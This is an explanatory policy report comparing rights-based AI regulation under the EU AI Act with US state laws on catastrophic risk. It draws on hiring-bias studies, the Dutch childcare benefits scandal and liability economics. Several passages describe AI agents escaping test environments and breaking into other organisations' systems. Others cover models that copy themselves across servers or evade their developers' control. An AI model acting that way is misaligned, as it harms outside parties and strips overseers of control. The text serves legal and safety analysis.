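# Regulating AI by harm to fundamental rights or by catastrophic risk

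## Two ways of defining AI risk in law

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) differ in the harm they are meant to prevent. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, deals mainly with harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, such as the right to equal treatment. Statutes in several US states focus on much rarer events that could each kill or injure many people, including events caused by a system that has escaped human control. The choice between these approaches also determines which companies have duties, when those duties begin and what an inspector would look for. Lawyers, developers and campaigners disagree about whether a law like the EU's can meaningfully regulate AI, and about what each kind of law leaves out.

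### Two cases

Hiring software trained on a company's past decisions can rank qualified women below men with the same record, so that recruiters never call them. Amazon began building a similar tool in 2014. It gave applicants one to five stars and was trained on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. Reuters reported in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Arab News, 2018) that the tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's" and graduates of two all-women's colleges. Amazon corrected those faults but could not be sure that others would not appear, and it had disbanded the team by early 2017. Its recruiters looked at the rankings but never relied on them alone, so the case is better evidence of how such bias arises than of how many women lost jobs because of it.

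Bias in newer software is less predictable. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested thirteen large language models, the kind behind chatbots, on pairs of fictitious candidates for real US job postings. The man and the woman in each pair had the same education and work history, and the model had to answer yes or no on whether to offer a telephone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured the men by 1.92 percentage points. Of the twelve later models, ten favoured the women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and two showed no gap.

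In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, however, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models to estimate a salary from male and female versions of the same résumé, and every model gave the male version a higher salary on average, by 0.98% to 2.82%. Some of that gap comes from wording, since the male versions also used adjectives such as "decisive" and the female versions ones such as "empathetic". Where Keita and colleagues could detect a separate effect of the name, title and pronouns, it made up roughly a third to three fifths of the gap. The two experiments used mostly different models, so their results do not contradict each other. A woman could plausibly gain at the interview stage and still lose on pay.

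In another case, a developer is testing an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on computers with little supervision. During the test, the agent escapes its closed environment and breaks into another organisation's systems, as agents did in the summer of 2026. Nobody has bought this agent or applied for anything through it. The organisation it breaks into may have no dealings with the developer, and the immediate damage may be slight. Much of the alarm is about a future escape by a more capable agent with a more important target.

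The hiring software harms a specific person, though she may never find out. The escaped agent may be more frightening even if it harms no one in particular.

### Rights, risk and the timing of duties

A fundamental right is a right that a constitution or treaty guarantees, such as life, privacy or equal treatment. In EU law, these rights are listed in the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which binds the EU's own institutions, and its member states when they apply EU law. The rights mostly bind private employers through ordinary legislation, such as the rules against sex discrimination at work. The AI Act is also ordinary legislation of this kind. In *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, an introduction to the Act, the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha (2025) identifies non-discrimination and privacy as the rights that most concerned the Act's makers.

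Fundamental rights can cover catastrophic harms as well as small or everyday ones. A pandemic engineered with the help of AI would violate many people's right to life, and an AI agent that stole medical records would violate the right to data protection. The difficulty, if there is one, is turning these rights into duties that a company can carry out.

"Risk" has a definition of its own. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines it in point 2 as the probability that a harm occurs combined with the severity of that harm. The definition comes without a formula. If one multiplies the two quantities, as engineers and insurers often do, then

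expected harm = probability × severity,

and a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths weighs exactly as much as the certainty of one. But the legislators did not write multiplication into the Act, or any other way of combining the two. Nothing in Article 3(2) therefore settles how a near-certain modest injury, such as a lost interview, compares with a remote and enormous one.

Article 3 contains no definition of harm either. Recital 5, part of the Act's preamble, describes harm broadly as material or immaterial, and physical, psychological, societal or economic. The European Parliament's negotiating text, which Digital Policy Alert reproduces, also defined "significant risk" by its severity, intensity, probability, duration and ability to affect one person, several people or a particular group. The final list of definitions omits that term. In practice, Article 3(2) does little by itself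 to classify AI systems, because the legislators weighed most of the risks in advance and set out the results as lists of uses.

Laws also differ in when they apply. An ex ante duty applies before harm occurs, such as a requirement to test software, document it and arrange for human oversight before selling it. An ex post remedy applies afterwards, typically as compensation or a court order. The lawsuit against Workday, a US company whose software many large employers use to screen applicants, seeks an ex post remedy. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reported in June that the company must face claims that its software unlawfully screened out people applying for jobs at other companies. According to Gao and colleagues, the claims concern Black applicants, women and older workers. The ruling allows the case to proceed but doesn't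 decide whether the software discriminated.

The AI Act works mostly ex ante. A company selling a high-risk system has to consider misuse as well as proper use. *Risk, reasonableness, and residual harm under the EU AI Act* describes a duty to anticipate reasonably foreseeable misuse and to apply measures tied to the state of the art. Recital 9 preserves existing ex post remedies, including compensation claims, and gives making them more effective as a further reason for the Act's record-keeping rules. For example, a rejected applicant who sues has a better chance if the seller had to keep documents that her lawyer can request.

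### How the AI Act is built

*Article 1*, in the European Commission's edition, states the purpose of the Act, starting with the EU's internal market and the uptake of trustworthy AI, followed by a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, including democracy, the rule of law and the environment. This order reflects the Act's history. Smuha writes that the Act was motivated both by gaps in existing law and by the fear that member states would each pass their own AI rules and split the European market. She calls the result "a product safety legislation at heart". Under this model, AI systems are goods like lifts or toys, which must meet common requirements before anyone may sell them.

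The requirements rise with the risk, up to outright bans. The European Commission, the EU's executive, counts nine prohibited practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition at work and in education, and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent, takes effect in December 2026.

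High-risk AI systems are the tier below the banned practices, and they fall into two groups. Some are safety parts of products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices. Others are used for a sensitive purpose listed in the law, such as hiring, credit scoring, marking exams or examining visa applications. Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and supplies it. Providers must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep documentation and logs, and ensure accuracy, cybersecurity and human oversight. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, has fewer duties. Public authorities must assess the effect on fundamental rights before using a high-risk system. Companies that use one to judge creditworthiness or price insurance must do the same, but an ordinary private employer that uses one to sort CVs does not have to.

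Whether an AI tool counts as high-risk depends heavily on how directly it influences a decision. In the European Commission's examples, software that scores and ranks job applicants is high-risk even if recruiters can override it, because the ranking is the main input to their choice and could place candidates of a certain gender lower or exclude them. Software that only schedules interviews is not high-risk, since it has no influence on who gets one. A tool that applicants use to polish their own CVs is not high-risk either.

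The high-risk duties do not yet apply. Under amendments that entered into force in July 2026, they start on 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses, including hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The amendments did not change the Act's purpose clause or its definition of risk, which keep their earlier wording in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Lighter transparency duties cover chatbots and AI-generated content. The Act places no new obligations on most other AI, from spam filters to video games.

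A scheme that sorts AI by its use leaves out AI that has no particular use. The Commission's draft of April 2021 had no rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their products. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by January 2023 it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) describes what followed. The Parliament's version of June 2023 was the first draft to take full account of such models. It also moved the Act further towards fundamental rights, which several governments resisted, including those of France, Germany, Italy and Spain. The treatment of general-purpose models was one of the most contested points in the negotiations, and the parties settled it on 8 December 2023 after 36 hours of talks.

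The compromise added separate rules for general-purpose models to the Act. With some exceptions, every provider of such a model must keep technical documentation, comply with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models, the provider must also evaluate the model, attack it in tests to find weaknesses, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties have applied since August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has had the power to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines.

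*Recital 110*, in the European Commission's edition, describes the risks that the legislators had in view. One is "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which means that a system pursues something other than what people wanted and that they may be unable to correct it. The recital also lists chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and models that copy themselves or train other models. The same sentence covers harmful bias and discrimination, so the recital includes both harm to fundamental rights and catastrophic risk. A recital explains a law and guides its interpretation without creating duties, and lawyers dispute how much of this list a company must act on.

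The AI Act is now too mixed to be described as a law about rights and contrasted with laws about catastrophe, as it often is. That description was reasonable for the 2021 draft, as long as one added product safety. Gstrein and colleagues call the final Act a "hybrid regulation", meaning that it combines product safety and standardisation with some protection of fundamental rights. The systemic-risk rules make it more mixed still, because they impose duties based on what a model can do, regardless of the purpose its provider had in mind. However, Article 1 does not list catastrophe or loss of control separately, so those dangers have to be covered under "safety" or as threats to rights.

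Several US states, California first, have instead passed laws on catastrophic risk. These laws apply to developers of the most advanced models and set numerical thresholds for the deaths, injuries or damage that count as catastrophic.

### Four tests

Whether such laws regulate "meaningfully" depends on a standard, and no statute or court supplies one. The four tests that follow are this report's own:

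1. The law defines the harm well enough for someone to check whether a company has done its duty.
2. The duty binds while someone can still prevent the harm.
3. Someone can detect a breach.
4. The sanction changes what companies do.

Sex discrimination in hiring looks easy to define, and up to a point it is. Gao and colleagues measured it as

gap = [P(yes | male) − P(yes | female)] × 100,

where P(yes | male) is the share of male candidates whom the model would call for an interview. A regulator could set a limit on that number and test any product against it. But Keita and colleagues measured salary and found a gap in favour of men, and a tool could stay within the limit on interviews while underpricing every woman it let through. Somebody has to choose the measure, and under the AI Act much of that work goes to the European bodies that write technical standards. The same problem arises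 with the agent. "Keep the system under control" gives an inspector almost nothing to inspect, whereas "the test machine has no route to the internet" is something she can go and look at.

The two cases differ more sharply in timing. Discrimination in hiring harms applicants one at a time, so a regulator who steps in after the first thousand rejections can still protect later applicants. An escaped agent can do all its damage in an afternoon. A duty that begins on the day of sale can protect job applicants, but it comes too late for an organisation that an agent broke into during testing.

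Both kinds of harm are hard to detect. A rejected applicant sees only her own rejection, so she cannot tell whether it was due to bias or chance. Gao and colleagues needed 48,048 matched pairs per model to measure gaps of a few percentage points, and they could query the models freely, which an applicant cannot do. The European Commission acknowledges that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a particular decision. The victim of an escaped agent may notice an intrusion without knowing where it came from, and the developer holds the records that would explain it.

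The Act's highest fines reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is larger. The Council of Europe's *Non-discrimination and equality*, from a human rights organisation separate from the EU, holds that remedies for discrimination must be adequate, proportionate and dissuasive. Only "dissuasive" concerns future conduct, and setting a maximum fine in a statute does not prove that it deters anyone. Better evidence would be a product that a company redesigned, delayed or withdrew because of the law, though companies also drop products for other reasons. Amazon gave up its recruiting tool years before the AI Act existed, and people who described the project to Reuters said that executives had lost hope in the tool, which was biased and also often recommended unqualified candidates.

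## The case for regulating by harm to rights and health

Many digital-rights groups and some AI researchers think the law should deal first with the harm AI systems already do to people's rights and health. Some also regard talk of catastrophe as a distraction. Others accept that catastrophic risk is real and object only to putting it first.

Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) argued for regulating the present harms of AI in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, a reply to an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risk. The letter, published on 28 March 2023, called for a pause of at least six months on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. It cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", their 2021 paper on the harms of large language models. Three days later they replied that the letter ignored what AI companies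 were already doing, and listed the exploitation of workers, the taking of data on a huge scale, the flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four signatories, told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." The four wanted the law to make companies disclose their training data and model designs, and answer for what their products produce.

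Kamala Harris, then US vice president, took a milder line in London that November, the day before she joined the British government's summit on AI safety. In *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2023) agreed that AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons could endanger humanity. She then described an older man who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, and asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs, and about the family of a young father imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. She concluded that AI safety should cover the "full spectrum" of risk, so she was arguing that these harms deserve equal standing with catastrophic risks, not priority over them.

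Her question also concerns how to measure severity, which the AI Act's definition of risk does not specify. Measuring severity by deaths gives almost no weight to the loss of a healthcare plan. A right, however, belongs to each person regardless of how many others suffer the same loss.

### Five arguments

The simplest argument is that these harms are already documented. CDT Europe, the Brussels counterpart of the American Center for Democracy and Technology, made this argument in comments on a draft of the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document that providers of general-purpose models can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. CDT Europe accepted that risk combines likelihood and severity, but complained that the drafters had favoured very severe harms whose likelihood nobody had established. Researchers had repeatedly found bias in existing models, but CDT Europe saw no clear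 evidence that current or imminent models added much to the danger of biological weapons or hacking from existing technology (their "marginal risk"). It called "loss of control" a fuzzy concept without clear evidence of severe risk. Small developers have limited staff and money, and what they use on speculative dangers is unavailable for documented ones. But CDT Europe wrote its comments before the Code was finished in 2025, and AI agents escaped from testing in the summer of 2026.

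Documented harms also have identifiable victims, who can sue. The applicants in the Workday case, for example, don't have to wait for a regulator to act. Private lawsuits spread enforcement among many people who each have a reason to pursue it, but nobody can claim compensation for a pandemic before it happens.

The courts that hear such claims have long experience with the rules. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), a report on the Dutch benefits scandal, relies on a definition of discrimination that the UN Human Rights Committee adopted in 1989. The definition covers distinctions on grounds such as race or national origin that have the "purpose or effect" of impairing people's equal enjoyment of their rights. Because effect is enough, a claimant need not prove what a programmer intended. Under one settled exception, a state may consider nationality when deciding whether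 someone has close enough ties to the country to qualify for welfare. Harris similarly pointed out that existing US laws on privacy and consumer protection already apply to AI companies.

A law about rights can place duties on the organisation that makes the decision, such as an employer, an insurer or a tax office, which knows what the decision is for and can stop using the tool. Gebru and colleagues put more of the weight on developers: "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders." Who bears the duty matters when one company builds a model and another uses it to reject people. To address this, CDT Europe wanted to require developers to tell the companies that build on their models how they had designed and trained them and how they had checked the data for bias, details that the draft Code reserved for the AI Office.

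Finally, supporters say that such a law does not depend on forecasts. Lawmakers can ban the use of nationality in fraud scores without predicting what AI will be able to do in 2030. Koning and Abdul-Aliyeva set out Amnesty's demand for this ban in *Amnesty International calls to ban discriminatory algorithms in its report Xenophobic Machines*, published by the digital-rights network EDRi. An inspector could check much of the compliance by reading the list of inputs. The ban would also cover proxies, which are neutral-looking data such as postcodes that reveal ethnicity, and finding those takes statistical work.

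This last argument is true only in a weaker form. Amnesty also wants public bodies to assess a system's effect on human rights while they are still designing it, and an assessment of a tool that nobody has used yet is a forecast. CDT Europe's case for broad duties on discrimination also rested partly on a forecast, that general-purpose models were likely to be used in many kinds of decisions. People can compare these forecasts with the record of similar tools, but they have much less to compare with a forecast about a system that escapes human control.

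### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In 2005 the Netherlands introduced a childcare benefit that covers part of the cost of registered childcare, up to 96% for a family on a low income. The state pays the benefit in advance and the tax authorities work out the exact entitlement later, so a family may have to return some of the money. From 2011 the government pursued suspected fraud with increasing severity, and in 2013 the tax authorities adopted what they called a risk classification model.

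According to Amnesty International, the model checked each application against several dozen risk factors and added points for every factor that applied. In symbols,

risk score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

where xᵢ is 1 if factor i applies and 0 if it does not, and wᵢ is the number of points for that factor. One factor was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and not being Dutch raised the score. Two parents with otherwise identical applications would therefore get different scores, and near the cut-off this could decide which of them the authorities investigated.

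The tax authorities had developed the model from past applications classed as correct or incorrect, and it included a self-learning element that could change how it worked. The more a new application resembled those classed as incorrect, the higher it scored. Such a method can repeat old suspicions, because officials find more errors in the groups they examine most closely. Dutch officials sometimes chose whom to examine by nationality. After a fraud alert involving 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality.

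The system approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent the highest-scoring ones to a civil servant. A family's payments were suspended as soon as its application was selected. The civil servant did not know why the score was high, but could label the parent a fraudster. The authorities could reclaim everything they had paid, often tens of thousands of euros, over a missing signature. If a parent labelled a fraudster owed more than €3,000, officials assumed intent or gross negligence without checking, and the parent could no longer repay in instalments. Families went bankrupt or lost their homes, and some parents became ill.

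Much of this was not caused by an algorithm. Amnesty International says its report covers a "small but important" part of the scandal, and it attributes the rest to harsh rules, officials who refused to explain their decisions and a requirement that fraud detection pay for itself. Even if an AI law had removed the citizenship factor, a Dutch family could still have received a ruinous bill because of a missing signature.

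Amnesty International found that the model breached rights in two main ways. It discriminated by nationality and amounted to racial profiling, and the secrecy around it denied parents an effective remedy because they could not contest a score that nobody would explain. The government replied that considering citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor. This defence is weak because asking whether someone is a Dutch citizen sorts people by nationality, even if it treats all foreigners alike. The cabinet had already admitted that parents with a foreign or second nationality were more likely to face investigation.

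The problems came to light slowly. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman reported on the disproportionately harsh treatment of 232 families, and the wider scandal became public in 2018. In July 2020, seven years after the model came into use, the Dutch data protection authority ruled that the processing of second nationalities was "unlawful, discriminatory, and therefore improper" (NL Times, *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality*, 2020). The tax office should have deleted those records in 2014, but in May 2018 it still held them for more than 1.4 million people. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the injustice unprecedented, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021.

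The data protection authority later fined the tax office €2.75 million under the EU's data protection law. The authority's chairman said that unlawful processing with an algorithm had violated the right to non-discrimination, according to IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*. In April 2022, the authority fined the tax office another €3.7 million over a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters. AP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022) reported that 270,000 people were on it. Neither fine required an AI statute, which supports the claim that existing law can cover these harms.

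By the end of 2025, 69,577 parents had applied for compensation and the government had recognised 43,753 as victims, according to the finance ministry's progress report (Ministerie van Financiën, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen*, 2026). Each victim is entitled to at least €30,000, and the average award was about €40,400. At that average, compensation for the recognised victims comes to almost €1.8 billion, several hundred times the two fines together.

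The number of victims is in dispute. The newspaper NRC reported in June 2026 that at least 20,000 parents had received compensation wrongly. State Secretary Sandra Palmen called this account incorrect and incomplete in a letter to parliament, the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026). She argued that postal records of a standard letter from the tax office could not prove how the office had treated a parent. She also refused to repeat the assessments, so the number is unlikely to become much more certain. The number also does not show how many people the algorithm harmed. Palmen's letter lists five criteria for finding that officials were biased against a parent, such as stopping the benefit without an individual assessment, but none of them concerns whether the model had selected the family.

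The scandal is mixed evidence that victims can obtain justice. About 14,740 parents failed the quick first check and gained recognition only after a fuller one. By June 2026, more than 20,000 parents had asked for damages beyond the standard award. Palmen wrote that the commission handling these claims would have needed another ten to twenty years without a change of system. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, ruled in June that penalty payments no longer prompted the government to decide on time. In October the government acknowledged, in a letter reproduced in 1848.nl's *Versnellingsmaatregelen afhandeling bezwaar en aanvullende schade* (2026), that the target of making every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027 was at risk.

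The courts are still extending the state's liability. In a case brought by the children of one affected parent, the district court in The Hague held the state liable for the harm they had suffered. The court published the ruling on 25 November 2026. In *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, members of parliament van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) asked the government about it.

The scandal is a stronger argument for duties that apply before a system is used than for lawsuits afterwards. The tax authorities never assessed the model's effect on human rights, and anyone who had read its list of risk factors would have seen that citizenship was one of them. The AI Act will require public authorities to assess the effect on fundamental rights of systems they use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits, but only from December 2027, fourteen years after the Dutch tax authorities adopted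 their model.

Denmark is another example, alongside the Netherlands. Fortune (2024) reported on an Amnesty study of Danish welfare algorithms, one of which used nationality to help identify people who had moved abroad while still drawing benefits. Amnesty found that 90% of the cases opened because of that algorithm involved no fraud. Without the success rate of ordinary checks, or a breakdown by nationality, we can't tell how many of these investigations of innocent people were due to discrimination.

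### A lawsuit over a chatbot

Private companies have faced similar questions about health in lawsuits over chatbots and self-harm. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother in Florida sued the maker of Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented characters. Her fourteen-year-old son had died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with the app's chatbots. She relied mainly on ordinary rules about negligence and defective products. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed and declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was constitutionally protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

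The case shows that existing law can be applied to a new product fairly quickly. But because the parties settled, no court decided whether the app was defective or whether it caused the boy's death. Causation would have been hard to prove, as it often is in suicide cases, and the next family to sue will have to argue it from the beginning.

### What the position leaves out

An obvious gap is careless conduct that has not yet harmed anyone. If a developer tests a dangerous agent carelessly and is lucky, it has violated nobody's rights, so nobody can sue. Supporters reply that protecting rights has never meant waiting for a lawsuit. Amnesty International wants binding impact assessments during design, development and use, and it wants to keep opaque "black box" systems out of high-risk settings altogether. These duties apply before harm occurs, so they could cover testing. But the assessor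 needs some idea of whose rights are at stake. That is easy for a benefits model, which has a known population of applicants, but an escaped agent could affect almost anyone. The assessor would have to start by asking what the system can do, as laws on catastrophic risk do.

Courts and settlements cannot undo some other harms, such as the death of a son or the years a child spends away from home. Some Dutch children went into care while their families were caught up in the childcare benefits scandal. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reported in September that, despite a promise, the authorities would not re-examine all the files on such removals for the time being. It described two sisters, aged 12 and 13, who had only recently come home from a foster family.

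Supporters of this approach answer that permanent harm is a reason to act earlier, and that catastrophes are not its only cause. Harris's examples make the same point, since a person can lose everything in an event that no disaster statute would cover. This is a good answer for individual tragedies. But when harm comes from thousands of separate decisions, a regulator can learn from the first families affected and protect the rest, even though the Dutch authorities failed to do so. A regulator would have no such chance in a single event that killed thousands of people at once.

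The hardest objection is that some dangers come from what a model can do, whatever anyone uses it for. A model that can find and exploit software flaws is dangerous if a thief uses it, and equally dangerous if it acts without instructions. Rules tied to hiring or benefits don't cover that danger. CDT Europe's best reply is that a model itself can also put rights at risk. Models memorise personal data from their training material and can reproduce it, and researchers have found that larger models memorise more. A biased general-purpose model can carry its bias into every product that companies build on it. A law based on rights can therefore regulate models directly, before anyone puts them to a particular use.

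CDT Europe also warns that controls on capabilities can restrict rights. Analysis that leads to a vaccine can be hard to distinguish from analysis that leads to a biological weapon, so a broad rule against helping with weapons could block lawful research and free expression. This is a reason to draft such rules narrowly, but it does not show that the danger from biological weapons is small.

CDT Europe's case on hacking and loss of control relied mainly on the lack of evidence. That judgement was about the models of the time and has to change as the models do. Gebru and colleagues argued instead that describing software as a powerful digital mind credits it with agency and lets its makers avoid responsibility. By that argument, if an agent escapes from a test, the developer is responsible for the break-in. That may well be the right rule for liability, but the developer still needs to know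 before the test how securely to confine the agent.

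## The case for regulating against catastrophe

People who think AI law should concentrate on catastrophe care most about what a developer does before a test or a release. They argue that some disasters cannot be remedied, so enforcement that depends on victims coming forward will come too late. They include well-known AI scientists, the sponsors of laws in California, New York and Illinois, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, one of the companies those laws bind. Many of them also want protection against discrimination.

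### Harm that no court can undo

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) set out the scientific case in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. The group of 25, mostly computer scientists, published the final version in *Science* in May 2024. Developers train an AI system by rewarding the behaviour they want, but the reward rarely captures everything they want, and the training data never include every situation. The system may therefore pursue a goal that nobody chose. If it is also good at hacking, persuasion and planning, it could copy itself across the world's servers, as computer worms do, and people might be unable to stop it.

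People could also lose control of AI systems without any system escaping. Companies and armies that pay staff to check an AI system's decisions may fall behind rivals that don't, so they may hand over one important task after another to AI. Bengio and colleagues warn that either way of losing control could become irreversible and, at worst, end in human extinction.

The argument from irreversibility is that regulating too late is a worse mistake than regulating too early. Bengio and colleagues write that "the costs of being unprepared far outweigh those of premature preparation". If lawmakers impose strict rules on a danger that turns out to be small, they waste money and delay useful products, but they can repeal the rules. If they wait and the danger turns out to be real, there may be nothing left to repair, whereas the parents in the Dutch benefits scandal could at least apply for compensation,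 though it came slowly.

Delay can also do irreversible harm. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI speeds up medical research, some patients will die because AI was slowed down, and repealing the rules later won't help them. Amodei still wants to slow AI down. The case for doing so depends on the size of the possible disaster as well as its permanence. It is very strong for human extinction but much weaker for an accident that kills 51 people, which is about the threshold in the American state laws.

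### When damages exceed a company's assets

The prospect of paying damages often makes companies take care to prevent ordinary accidents, as supporters of lawsuits can point out. But the economist Steven Shavell (1983) found in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* that liability gives too little incentive for care if victims might not sue, or if the company could not pay for all the harm.

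Some invented figures show how this works. An AI company has assets of $50 billion, and an accident with its model would cause $1 trillion of harm. A precaution costing $200 million would cut the chance of that accident in a given year from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. Then

expected benefit to society = 0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion,

expected saving to the company = 0.001 × $50 billion = $50 million.

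The precaution is worth five times what it costs, but a company that cared only about money would not take it, because the company cannot lose more than it owns. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. The problem grows with the size of the harm, so it is worst for the catastrophes this position aims to prevent.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives other reasons to expect AI companies to take too little care. They are racing for market share, rivals can copy their safety research without paying for it, and founders of young companies tend to be overconfident. Trout also distinguishes accidents that harm a company's customers from those that harm outsiders. Customers can take their business elsewhere, which gives the company a reason to be careful even without a lawsuit. Outsiders, such as an organisation that an escaped agent breaks into, can't put that pressure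 on the company.

Trout proposes compulsory insurance against catastrophe, ideally from a mutual insurer that covers and supervises the few major developers. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though the company did not fund the research. Gabriel Weil instead proposes that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that tend to go with uninsurable ones. A developer would then pay heavily for a minor break-in if the same failure could have caused a disaster. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) objects that such damages would be unprecedented, that courts may struggle to find suitable accidents, and that developers would get only a vague idea from the penalties of what to change. A state could not take over as insurer against extinction, because it could not pay either.

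None of this proves that regulation works better than liability. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, lists four things to consider: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether victims are likely to sue, and what each system costs to run. For catastrophic risk, inability to pay and the difficulty of tracing an attack to its source are reasons for regulation. But developers know far more about their models than any official does, which is a reason for liability. In Shavell's 1983 model, regulation falls short too, because the regulator does not know enough about the risk.

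Amodei wants both regulation and liability. In a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he rejects the view that liability alone can ensure safety, but adds that companies should remain liable for careless conduct even if they have complied with every AI statute. This seems right, because a company that could lose at most $50 billion still has reason to avoid losing it.

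### Duties before release

Once a developer releases a model that can help design a biological weapon, any user might misuse it. Only the developer can test such a model or hold it back before release. Bengio and colleagues therefore want outside auditors to have deep access to frontier models, the most advanced ones, from the start of development.

They would also address the regulator's ignorance by putting the burden of proof on the company. Before taking a dangerous step, the developer would have to present a "safety case", a structured argument that the system will stay within set limits, made up of claims that evidence could refute. Companies already do this in aviation and for medical devices. Government experts would set the limits and check the argument, and developers would be liable if their claims proved false. Officials would not have to discover every danger themselves, but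 they would still need to know enough to recognise a bad argument.

Amodei came to support binding rules more slowly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he writes that in 2023 and 2024 the form of the risks was still unclear, so an early law might have created useless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported laws that only required companies to disclose their safety procedures and report incidents. By June 2026 he thought "the risks are clearly here" and wanted the government to regulate frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Independent testers would examine each model for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed.

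Amodei's proposal of November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), goes further. It names five elements for a federal law, and Lifland (2026) quotes much of the detail in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using a new one internally, and evaluators with roughly the same access as employees would check their work. The government could block internal training and use as well as commercial release. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. The waiting period is meant to prevent a chain of AI systems from building their successors without any person understanding the process.

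Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, supports most of these measures but thinks they are too weak. The group's model suggests that the wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months. Lifland would rather pause AI research and seek an agreement with China, whereas Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable.

Anthropic has an obvious interest in how AI is regulated, and Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused it of "regulatory capture", or shaping rules to suit itself. A confidential draft bill from the company lends some support to that accusation. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), which drew on Politico's reporting, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge before it could stop a release, and no other agency could suspend a model. These limits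 protect developers, but they also make it harder for a president to punish a company for political reasons, a danger Amodei had raised in June. The bill would still place tighter restrictions on Anthropic than any state law does.

### California's definition, clause by clause

The state laws are mainly about disclosure, but legislators presented them as a way to act in time. The Illinois sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, wanted safeguards "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks*. Governor JB Pritzker gave a different reason when he signed the bill, warning against letting a few companies "push the costs and detriment onto ordinary people", as the Daily Herald reported. Many digital-rights groups would share that argument.

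California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, defines catastrophic risk, and the other two states have largely adopted its definition. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the full text, and most of its phrases limit what the law covers.

The risk must be "foreseeable and material", so a developer need not plan for every imaginable disaster. It can arise from the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. This wording covers unreleased models, including any that might be stolen from the company's servers. The model must "materially contribute" to the harm but need not be its only cause.

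The harm has to be the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. If K is the number of people killed or seriously injured, and D is the property damage, the condition is

K > 50 or D > $1 billion.

SB 53 does not add deaths and property damage together, so an incident that caused 40 deaths and $900 million of damage would not count as a catastrophe. Property includes intangible property such as data, but a fall in a company's share price does not count as damage, however large.

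The harm must result from "a single incident" in which the model does at least one of three things: gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evades the control of its developer or user.

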